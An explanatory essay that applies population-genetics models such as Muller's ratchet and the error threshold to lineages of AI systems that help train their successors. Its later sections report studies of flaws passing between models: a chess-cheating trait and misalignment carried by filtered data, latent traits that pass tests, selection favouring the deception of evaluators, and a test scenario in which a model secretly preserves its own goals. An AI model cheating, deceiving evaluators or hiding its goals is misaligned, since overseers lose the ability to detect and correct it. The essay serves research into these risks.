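# Population-genetic parameters applied to lineages of AI systems

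## AI systems that help build their successors, and the five quantities in question

Population genetics studies how inherited variants become more or less common from one generation to the next. Much of it concerns how often harmful variants arise, how quickly selection removes them, and when they build up despite selection. Some writers now ask similar questions about AI systems, because these systems do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. A flaw here means a heritable property that makes a system worse by the standards of the people it should serve. Flaws may pass to a successor through the code, data or methods that the older system supplies. If each system also adds flaws of its own, the total may grow along the lineage, the line of systems in which each inherits weights, data, code or methods from earlier ones.

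Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has stated a version of this worry about its own products. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, considers a future in which AI systems design and train their successors. Misalignment, behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, is rare in present models, but Favaro and Clark write that it "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. They also consider it possible that models will be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have not reached.

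The essay gives no rate at which flaws compound, and inheritance alone would not make them compound. A lineage gets worse only if new flaws arise faster than testing and repair remove old ones. Population genetics has a well-developed theory of this balance in living things, which is the reason to try it on AI lineages.

### How a model is made, and where AI takes part

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the main training run, which can use thousands of chips for weeks or months, a program adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

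Developers then adapt the model by training it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. They then test the model for ability and for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. A version that does badly may go back for more training or never be released. A candidate is a possible successor that developers build and test but may not keep, and only some candidates are released.

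AI is now involved in all of these stages. Models write and review the software that runs the training, and they generate training data such as practice problems, worked solutions and sample conversations. They also grade the new model's answers. An ordinary program can check whether code passes its tests, but deciding whether a reply is honest or helpful takes judgement, and developers often use another model for that. If the grader favours confident wording, the new model learns to use it, even though the two share no weights. Models also run experiments, and the results influence how developers train the next system.

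### How far this had gone by late 2026

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

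An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this kind of review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Human engineers had written that code, so the figure measures how well Claude catches human mistakes. The analysis did not measure how well Claude catches mistakes made by other Claude models, which matters more for a lineage.

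Claude also does well at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

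A more open-ended trial, also from April 2026, had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

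The models remain weaker at judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. A Claude judge with access to how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

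Outside measurements show a similar pattern. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Anthropic gives the doubling time as roughly four months, down from seven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, concluded from tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and some capabilities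 were still growing exponentially. The update also added work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This weakness matters for inherited flaws because developers use evaluations to find them.

How much all this speeds up AI development is harder to establish. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team had unusual access to the company's internal data. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and it falls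 to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the central figure.

There are reasons to discount it further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates from benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. The benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Building a successor is a long task in a real company, and such tasks are messier than test tasks.

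Nobody has yet reported a frontier model that built its successor alone. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. For now, people set the goals, decide which results to trust and choose which candidate to release. But earlier models increasingly supply the code, data, grades and experimental results they use, which is enough for flaws to pass down a lineage.

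### A hundred bacteria and one mutation

The Wright–Fisher model is the simplest model of inheritance in a finite population. Pritchard (2023), in *Genetic Drift*, a chapter of a textbook on the human genome, explains it using a bag that holds every copy of a gene in the population. To form the next generation, we draw one copy at random, record which version it is, put it back, and repeat until the new generation is full. Pritchard's bag holds two copies for each individual because human chromosomes come in pairs. Bacteria have one copy each, so a population of 100 bacteria takes 100 draws.

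A generation is one complete round of draws, in which the offspring replace all the parents at once. Real bacteria divide at different times, so biologists instead use an average interval between parent and offspring.

Suppose one of the 100 bacteria acquires a mutation that, for the moment, makes no difference to the cell. Each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the mutant. On average the next generation will contain one mutant, but the actual number varies. The chance of none is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. Each round starts from the number the previous one produced, so the mutation's frequency changes at random over the generations.

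This wandering is genetic drift, random change in how common variants are. It happens because each generation is a finite sample of the last. The drift ends when the mutation vanishes or reaches fixation, meaning that every cell carries it. According to Pritchard, the chance that a mutation with no effect eventually reaches fixation equals its present frequency, here 1 in 100.

The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional difference a variant makes to the number of offspring its carrier leaves. If mutant cells leave 95 offspring for every 100 that normal cells leave, s is 0.05 against the mutation, and each mutant copy in the bag counts as only 0.95 of a copy. In this theory, "harmful" means only that a mutation reduces the number of offspring its carrier leaves. A mutation that made the bacteria more dangerous to a patient without changing how many offspring they left would have an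 s of zero.

The mutation rate, U, is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring per generation. It differs from u, the error rate per copied site. If a bacterium has a million sites and u is one in 10 million, each offspring receives 0.1 new mutations on average. If one in ten of those mutations is harmful, U is 0.01, and a population of 100 gets an average of one new harmful mutation per generation. U can be much smaller than the total number of new mutations per offspring. A human child has about 70 new mutations, and Pritchard treats the vast majority of such changes as neutral.

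Recombination produces offspring that combine inherited parts from more than one parent. Bacteria that reproduce only by splitting in two don't recombine, so each daughter cell receives its parent's whole genome, including any harmful mutations. If one cell carries a harmful mutation in one gene and a second cell carries a harmful mutation in another, recombination between them can produce a cell with neither. If the cells only divide, their descendants can lose a harmful mutation only through a new mutation that happens to reverse it.

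The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of random drift as the real one. For the bacteria in the bag, it is 100. In nature, it is usually much smaller than the actual number of individuals, because some leave more offspring than others. Pritchard gives the example of elephant seals, whose dominant males can control harems of up to 50 females, so a few males father much of the next generation.

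Population crashes have a similar effect. If the bacteria number 100 for nine generations and 10 in the tenth, the average headcount is 91. But drift depends on the harmonic mean, which gives small generations much more weight, so the single crash nearly halves Ne, to about 53.

### When drift outweighs selection

Selection pushes a harmful mutation steadily towards extinction, while drift pushes it about at random. Which of them prevails depends on s and Ne together. The geneticist Motoo Kimura published an approximate formula for the outcome in 1962. For a single harmful mutation in a population like the one in the bag, where Ne equals the headcount N, the chance of fixation is

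(e^(2s) − 1) / (e^(2Ns) − 1)

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. With N at 100, the formula gives these values:

| s against the mutation | N × s | Chance of eventual fixation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit as s shrinks) | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.01 | 1 | about 1 in 320 |
| 0.05 | 5 | about 1 in 200,000 |

A mutation that reduces its carrier's offspring by 0.1% is almost as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, but a mutation that reduces them by 5% has practically no chance. The change comes around s = 0.01, which is 1/Ne for this population. Hence the rule of thumb that drift outweighs selection when s is well below 1/Ne.

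This is because drift takes on the order of Ne generations to carry a variant from an intermediate frequency to fixation or loss. Over that many generations, the cumulative effect of selection is about Ne times s. If that product is much less than 1, drift fixes or eliminates the variant before selection has had time to make much difference.

The mutation rate then determines how fast the damage builds up. With one new harmful mutation per generation, and s at 0.001 for each, about one fixes every 110 generations. With s at 0.05, the wait is around 200,000 generations. It is the mild mutations that accumulate, because selection hardly notices them one at a time, although a hundred of them together may do serious harm. In a population of 10,000, even those with s at 0.001 would practically never fix. (This arithmetic treats each mutation separately. That is fair while harmful mutations are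 rare, and it fails when many of them sit together in genomes that do not recombine.)

So the same theory predicts steady decay in one population and negligible decay in another, depending only on the values of these quantities. Biologists have also described three more specific processes of decline, Muller's ratchet, mutational meltdown and the error threshold, and each requires the quantities to fall within certain ranges. Whether flaws will pile up in AI systems as mutations do therefore depends on how many candidates actually contribute to the next generation, how many new flaws each one brings, and how strongly developers' choices act against a flaw of a given size.

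The claim that the quantities have counterparts in AI lineages is also open to dispute. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that mutations in DNA are small, random and approximately reversible, whereas an advanced AI might design a descendant that has little in common with it. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a branching tree of designs, and defines fitness as the computing power that people allot to a program's descendants. Under this definition, a harmful trait does not necessarily reduce fitness. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness, selection favours deception along with ability. For a flaw of that kind, s has the opposite sign to that of a flaw that reduces fitness, and a larger Ne would help it to spread.

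## Three ways inherited damage builds up, and what each requires

Kimura's formula treats each harmful mutation separately, which works poorly for organisms that never recombine. In these organisms, selection can remove a harmful mutation only by removing the whole genome that carries it, and a population can permanently lose its best genome.

Damage can build up in such organisms in three ways. In Muller's ratchet, a finite population loses its least damaged members, then the next least damaged, and so on. In mutational meltdown, the losses go far enough to shrink the population, which speeds up further losses. Beyond the error threshold, copying is so inaccurate that selection cannot keep the best sequence, however large the population is.

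### Muller's ratchet

The geneticist Hermann Muller proposed the ratchet as a possible explanation for the advantage of sexual reproduction, according to *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018). Without recombination, a population would slowly lose its healthiest members and have no way to get them back. John Haigh put the idea into mathematical form in 1978.

Haigh's model has N individuals that reproduce without recombination. Every mutation is harmful and multiplies its carrier's expected number of offspring by 1 − s, so an individual with k mutations has a fitness of (1 − s)^k. Each offspring acquires U new mutations on average, and the chance of acquiring none is e^(−U).

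Individuals can be sorted into classes by number of mutations. Mutation moves offspring into the more damaged classes, while selection favours the less damaged ones, and in a very large population the two come into balance. The undamaged class must then exactly replace itself. Only a fraction e^(−U) of its offspring are undamaged, so its members must leave e^U times as many offspring as the average individual. Average fitness is therefore e^(−U) relative to the undamaged class.

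The number of mutations per individual follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events. If the mean of that distribution is m, average fitness works out at e^(−ms). This equals e^(−U) when m = U/s. A Poisson distribution with that mean puts a fraction e^(−U/s) of individuals in the class with no mutations, so the expected size of the undamaged class is

n0 = N e^(−U/s)

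If U is 0.1 and s is 0.02, the average individual carries U/s = 5 harmful mutations, and about 0.67% of individuals carry none. That is about 67 individuals in a population of 10,000, but only 0.07 in a population of 10, which will therefore usually have no undamaged members. Milder mutations leave fewer undamaged individuals because they stay in the population longer before selection removes them. In the population of 10,000, the average number of undamaged members would be less than one with s at 0.01 and about 3,700 with s at 0.1.

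The 67 undamaged individuals are a small part of a large population, and their number drifts by chance from one generation to the next. Eventually none of them leaves an undamaged offspring, and the least damaged individuals then carry one mutation each. This loss is called a click of the ratchet. The class with one mutation then settles at around 67 individuals, and it can be lost by chance in the same way.

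The loss is permanent unless something re-creates an undamaged genome. A back mutation could do so by exactly reversing an earlier one, but it has to hit one particular site in a long genome. With u at 1 in 10 million, an offspring has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of reversing a given mutation, while at U = 0.1 it has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of acquiring another.

Recombination is much more effective, but it works only while some member of the population still has an undamaged copy of each gene. Undamaged copies can remain after a click of the ratchet because the survivors may all carry different mutations, but one of these mutations usually becomes fixed soon afterwards. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* describes simulations of bacteria that take up DNA from their surroundings. In these simulations, recombination could reverse the ratchet only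 before a mutation became fixed, unless the loose DNA broke down very slowly, because old DNA from dead cells can preserve a version of a gene that the living cells have lost.

Compensatory mutations can also offset the damage by reducing the harm from an earlier mutation without reversing it. *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution* (Howe and Denver, 2008) examines wild strains of a nematode worm. Many strains carried harmful deletions in their mitochondrial DNA, and those with a higher proportion of damaged copies tended to leave fewer offspring. Some strains also had mutations that probably keep the damaged copies rare.

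### How fast the ratchet turns

*Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time* (2013) proves that without back mutation the ratchet will eventually click in any finite population of this kind, whatever the values of N, U and s. The basic reason is that in each generation there is some chance, however small, that every individual mutates at once. The proof puts no useful limit on how long this takes, and it can take far longer than any species lasts.

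*How often does the ratchet click?* (2007) recounts that Haigh's simulations suggested the average time between clicks rises roughly in line with n0, at least for n0 between 1 and 25. Later work found that n0 alone is not enough to predict the rate. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* (Metzger and Eule, 2013) distinguishes two regimes based on the product of n0 and s. When the product is small, clicks follow one another quickly. When it is large, only a rare, large fluctuation can eliminate the best class, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the product. In the population of 10,000, the product is about 1.3, so clicks are fairly frequent. In a population of a million with the same U and s, it is about 135, and the ratchet practically never clicks.

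Experiments confirm that small populations decay. *Genome instability footprint under rapamycin and hydroxyurea treatments* describes yeast lines that researchers repeatedly reduced to a single, randomly chosen cell. Choosing at random gives a fast-growing cell no advantage, so harmful mutations can accumulate almost as if they were neutral. In lines exposed to hydroxyurea, a drug that interferes with DNA copying, the cells' average doubling time rose from 2.06 to 2.23 hours after 15 of these bottlenecks, and to 2.42 hours after 60. When the same lineages evolved under the drug in large populations, the adapted cells doubled in 1.91 hours.

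Lines exposed to another drug, rapamycin, went through similar bottlenecks without slowing significantly (1.99 hours at the start and 2.03 at the end). A small population therefore does not guarantee visible decay within a given time, and the supply of harmful mutations presumably matters too. The experiment is also more extreme than Haigh's model, because each bottleneck leaves only one cell and selection has no best class to maintain. The results therefore support the premise about drift but do not test the formula for n0.

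Researchers have seen similar declines in several viruses and in *Salmonella*. According to *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli*, *Salmonella* lineages that could not exchange genes accumulated harmful mutations, and some lost the ability to make certain amino acids. Wild strains of the related bacterium *E. coli* can generally still make all 20 amino acids, even though a mutation that disabled any one of 59 genes would take away that ability. So the decay seen in laboratory lineages is not inevitable in the wild.

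### Mutational meltdown

In Haigh's model, the population stays at size N no matter how much damage it carries. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, calls this soft selection, where only differences in fitness between individuals matter. Mutational meltdown requires hard selection, where the population shrinks if its members leave too few offspring.

Loewe and Lamatsch (2008), in *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, use a simple formula for when meltdown begins. Let Rmax be the largest number of offspring that an undamaged individual can leave. Each click multiplies this number by 1 − s, so after C clicks it is Rmax(1 − s)^C. Once it falls below 1, the population can no longer replace itself. Solving for C gives

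C = log(1/Rmax) / log(1 − s)

With Rmax at 10 and s at 0.01, meltdown begins after about 229 clicks, or about 23,000 generations if a click takes 100 generations on average. A species that can leave 500 offspring has fifty times the reproductive capacity but takes only 2.7 times as long to reach meltdown, about 618 clicks, because each click removes a fixed percentage of the remaining capacity.

Until meltdown begins, the damage may not reduce the population. Most species produce many more young than their habitat can support, so the population can stay level while this surplus shrinks. Once the population falls, n0 falls in proportion. In the earlier example, a drop from 10,000 individuals to 1,000 would cut the best class from about 67 to 7. The ratchet then clicks faster, which reduces the population further. Loewe and Lamatsch consider this last stage so brief that they leave it out of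 their extinction times, which they calculate by multiplying the number of clicks by the average time between clicks.

Loewe and Lamatsch applied the method to the Amazon molly, a small fish from Texas and Mexico. All Amazon mollies are female, and a daughter normally inherits her mother's genome unchanged. The eggs need sperm from a related species to start developing, but the offspring usually inherit none of the male's DNA. The living population seems to descend from a single cross between two sexual species, which Loewe and Lamatsch dated to between 40,000 and 100,000 years ago.

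Their predictions combined formulas for the click rate with more than 24,000 computer simulations. The most dangerous mutations were those of intermediate effect, with s between about 0.005 and 0.05 at the mutation rates they thought likely. Weaker mutations accumulate without doing much harm, and selection removes stronger ones before they can accumulate. The results depended heavily on U, which here counts only mutations in or near the dangerous range:

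| U | Shortest predicted time to extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 3 million years |
| 0.05 | about 200,000 years |
| 0.1 | about 50,000 years |
| 0.5 | about 5,000 years |
| 1 | about 300 years |

Population size mattered much less. Even 10 million fish would not have been safe at the higher mutation rates, because n0 rises only in proportion to N but falls exponentially as U/s rises. At Loewe and Lamatsch's best estimate of U, 0.4, the species should have died out within a few thousand years. They called its survival a "genomic decay paradox" and concluded that some further process was probably protecting it.

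The inputs were very uncertain. Nobody had measured the mutation rate in this fish, so Loewe and Lamatsch extrapolated it from fruit flies, mice and other species. They estimated that between 10% and 50% of potentially harmful mutations had effects in the dangerous range. Their plausible values for U ran from 0.04 to 0.9, a range consistent with both long-term survival and rapid extinction. The fish showed no obvious decline. Wild females carried 28 embryos on average, compared with 27 in a sexual sister species.

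Genome sequencing has since explained part of the paradox. Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species*, found that the Amazon molly had accumulated mutations faster than its sexual relatives, but that the share of those mutations that altered proteins was almost the same as in the sexual species. If selection had been failing, that share would have been unusually large.

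The probable reason is gene conversion, in which a cell overwrites a stretch of DNA on one chromosome with the matching stretch from its partner. This can erase a new mutation or give the fish a second copy of it. Ricemeyer and colleagues found 195,406 conversions at the sites of fairly recent mutations. Of these, 178,605 had restored the older version and 16,801 had spread the new one, a ratio of 10.6 to 1. Conversion was most likely to have eliminated the mutations that do the most damage to proteins. The researchers infer that conversion produces fish with and without a given mutation, and that selection then favours the healthier ones.

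Loewe and Lamatsch had calculated that exchange between a fish's own chromosomes could not resolve the paradox by itself. The new data suggest that this exchange has a larger effect than they allowed for, though their mutation rate may also have been too high. In either case, the species has survived at least ten times as long as a model with reasonable-looking inputs predicted.

### The error threshold

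The error threshold comes from work on the origin of life. In 1971 Manfred Eigen studied how much information the first self-copying molecules could have preserved despite copying errors. The simplest version of his theory has one best sequence and many others, all equally inferior. For every copy an inferior sequence leaves, the best sequence leaves σ copies.

Not all of those copies are perfect. If the sequence has L sites, and u is the chance of an error at each, the chance of an error-free copy is (1 − u)^L. When u is small this is very close to e^(−uL). Errors cost the inferior sequences nothing in this model, because a miscopied inferior sequence is almost always just another inferior sequence. The best sequence can therefore hold its place only if its advantage more than makes up for its spoiled copies:

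σ e^(−uL) > 1, or uL < ln σ

If every error is harmful, uL is the same quantity as U. With σ at 10 and L at 10,000, ln σ is about 2.3, so u must be below about 0.00023, or roughly one error in 4,300 sites. Making the sequence ten times as long lowers this limit tenfold, but raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles it. With an advantage of 2% (σ = 1.02), the limit would be about 0.000002.

The best sequence's share of the population falls gradually as u rises towards the threshold. Below the threshold, the share settles at (σe^(−uL) − 1)/(σ − 1). With the same σ and L, that is about 30% when u is 0.0001, 4% when u is 0.0002, and zero just above 0.00023. If back mutations occur, they keep re-creating the best sequence, so a trace of it remains even beyond that point.

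A population can survive crossing the threshold. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) illustrates this with two types, the first fitter but more sensitive to errors. Suppose the first type leaves 3 offspring and the second leaves 2, and errors affect the first type's offspring twice as often. When errors affect half of the first type's offspring and a quarter of the second's, each type leaves 1.5 accurate copies of itself. At higher error rates the second type displaces the first, but the population keeps growing until errors affect half of the second type's offspring. Beyond that point it dies out, because errors in the second type's offspring are fatal.

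Bull and colleagues noted in 2005 that no experiment had yet demonstrated an error threshold. But laboratory work on RNA has supplied measured error rates for the formula. *Brave new RNA world(s)* describes QT45, a 45-nucleotide RNA molecule that can copy RNA. It made its own complementary strand with 94.1% accuracy per nucleotide. At that accuracy, only about 6.5% of copies would be free of errors, so σ would have to be above 15. Reproducing the original takes two rounds of copying, first to the complementary strand and then back. If both were equally accurate, σ would have to be about 240.

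That figure is probably too strict, because some errors are harmless. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* concludes that, among RNA sequences of the same length, those with more harmless one-letter variants tend to tolerate higher error rates. In any case, QT45 is far from sustaining a population. When the researchers supplied selected building blocks, it copied itself with a yield of about 0.2% in 72 days.

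### Population size and extinction

Muller's ratchet and the error threshold are easy to confuse because both end with the loss of the best type. Wilke distinguishes them by the role of population size. The ratchet depends on chance fluctuations, which matter less as a population grows and vanish in an infinite one. The error threshold exists even in an infinite population, and its position depends only weakly on population size.

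With U at 0.1 and s at 0.02, raising N from 10,000 to a million increases the undamaged class from 67 to about 6,700, which practically stops the ratchet. Raising N does not help a population beyond the error threshold, because the condition uL < ln σ does not include N. Such a population needs more accurate copying, a shorter sequence or a best sequence with a larger advantage. Whether a threshold exists, and where, also depends on how fitness falls as errors accumulate.

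A high mutation rate can also drive a population extinct directly. According to *Why are viral genomes so fragile?*, a small viral population can escape extinction and keep growing only if w0e^(−U) is above 1, where w0 is the average number of offspring an undamaged virus leaves. If w0 is 10, U must be below 2.3. Eigen's formula has the same form, but in place of w0 it uses σ, which is an advantage over competitors rather than a number of offspring.

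Some antiviral treatments exploit this limit. Ribavirin raises the mutation rate of some RNA viruses, and researchers have used drugs of this kind to wipe out viral populations in experiments. Many of these researchers described the result as crossing the error threshold. Wilke argues that "extinction" is a better term, as do Bull and colleagues, because the population dies out instead of being taken over by an inferior but hardier type.

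How well the inferior types can survive alone determines which limit a population reaches first. *Eigen's error threshold and mutational meltdown in a quasispecies model*, by Bagnoli and Bezzi, includes both limits in one model. Suppose the best type leaves 2 offspring and every other type leaves 0.5. If copying worsens until fewer than half of the best type's offspring are accurate copies, the best type no longer replaces itself and the whole population dies out. The other types would displace it only if the proportion fell below a quarter, so extinction comes first. Bagnoli and Bezzi call this extinction mutational meltdown, although their model leaves out drift and therefore has no ratchet.

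The middle column below lists the conditions for meltdown in the narrower sense of a feedback between the ratchet and falling population size. An AI lineage would have to meet the conditions in a process's column for that process to occur in it.

| Condition | Muller's ratchet | Mutational meltdown | Error threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population size | Finite; clicks are frequent only if n0 × s is small | Finite, and able to shrink | Any size, even infinite |
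| Mutation rate | Any U above zero, but a low U makes clicks very rare | High enough for log(1/Rmax)/log(1 − s) clicks in the time available | uL above ln σ |
| Effect of each mutation | Mild enough to escape removal by selection | Mild enough to accumulate, but large enough to reduce the number of offspring | Large enough to cost the best sequence its advantage σ |
| Recombination, back mutation and compensation | Absent or too rare to restore what is lost | Absent or too rare to restore what is lost | Need not be absent; back mutation preserves a trace of the best sequence, and recombination can shift the threshold |
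| Fitness that matters | Relative to other members of the population | Absolute: offspring must fall below replacement | Relative to other members of the population |
| Outcome | Repeated loss of the least damaged class | Extinction | Loss of the best sequence, while the population may survive |

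## What is inherited and what counts as a generation

Muller's ratchet, mutational meltdown and the error threshold all work generation by generation. In bacteria a generation is easy to recognise, because a dividing cell passes on its whole genome at once. An AI system inherits its weights, training data, code, written specifications, graders and stored notes separately. The data may come from last month's model and the grader from a two-year-old one, so the length of a generation depends on which of these we follow.

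### Weights, code and written text

A model's weights are the closest counterpart to a genome. Computers copy them exactly, so they change mainly during training, whereas DNA changes mostly through copying errors. Developers who want a variant of a model usually fine-tune it, which means training a copy further on a smaller set of examples. They also change weights without training when they quantize a model, rounding its weights to make it cheaper to run.

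Flaws pass easily from a model to its descendants through the weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, cite earlier work on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts designed on a base model worked better against its fine-tuned versions than prompts designed on unrelated models did. But further training can remove a flaw. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, deliberately misaligned several models with bad answers and then fine-tuned them on good ones. Most sets of good answers brought misalignment close to zero, even when they covered a different subject or task from the bad answers.

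Code can also be copied exactly, and developers tend to edit old training code instead of starting again. A bug that cuts off the end of every document will affect each new model trained with that code until someone finds it, whether or not the models share weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, provides a harmless example. About 30% of the models derived from other models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", probably because widely used fine-tuning software writes that text.

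A written specification describes how a developer wants its models to behave. Developers can copy the document exactly, but models learn the behaviour from examples and grades based on it, so two models trained under the same document can behave differently. A badly written rule, such as one that rewards agreeing with the user, could affect every model trained under it, but people can read the rule and correct it.

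Agents that work over many sessions may keep notes on what they have tried, and a later model can use these notes without any training. The notes stay the same unless an agent rewrites them. Suppose one agent records that a test failed twice, perhaps because a disk was full, and the next shortens this to "unreliable test". A third agent might then skip a test that would have caught a real fault. Deleting the note would end the problem, unless the third agent's work had already gone into the code or training data.

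### Subliminal learning

Training data is harder to assess, because a model can learn things from it that no reader would find there. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which the researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers that the researchers had made broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after a filter removed numbers with bad associations.

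The teacher and student in this experiment came from the same base model. The same weights produce both a model's numbers and its remarks about animals, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers can shift its remarks as well. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If the two models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher on the task the teacher was trained on. When the teacher and student came from different base models, the preference for owls did not transfer.

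Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary prose. Their teachers paraphrased sentences on other subjects, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that altered the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral one, and 18 points more often when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was only 2 or 3 points for wolves and elephants, and was not statistically significant for owls.

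*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that more complicated traits can pass too. One teacher always tried to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by cheating. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untreated model. Another teacher counted the letters in a text correctly 95% of the time. A student trained on its answers to unrelated questions did so 60% of the time, up from 27%. A third teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and its student did so 23.5% of the time, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

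The copying is inexact. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, student models always fell short of their teachers, and some effects were strong only when the student was given the probabilities the teacher assigned to many possible next words. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a preference similar, but not identical, to the teacher's.

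Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait for ten generations. They fine-tuned a small model, the first teacher, to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the first student, on those numbers. Each student wrote the numbers used to train the next. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, so after the first step each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous rate. These figures come from three lineages, two of which the researchers chose because much of the teacher's output passed a filter.

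A model could also carry the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions used in training, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers. Adding a student's shift to the untreated model, also without the instructions, made it mention owls in about 19% of its answers. A model with an inherited flaw could therefore pass a test run under the wrong conditions.

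How much this matters for large models is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when training could change all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves 50% of the time under the instructions used in training and 13% without them, against a baseline of 9%. Vo and colleagues used LoRA, as did Dubiński and colleagues.

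A main training run changes every weight and normally starts from random values, so it lacks both the restricted training and the shared starting point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is still possible when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Gisler and colleagues point out that traces of the trait remained in that work's text despite filtering, so the students may have learned it partly in the ordinary way. Flaws could therefore plausibly spread through subliminal learning between models fine-tuned from the same base, but it is doubtful that they spread this way between models from separate main runs.

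### What the training data says about AI

What training text says about AI can influence even a model trained from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

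The researchers then gave each model up to 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The synthetic documents dealt with situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The researchers wrote none for the remaining third, to see whether the effect would generalise.

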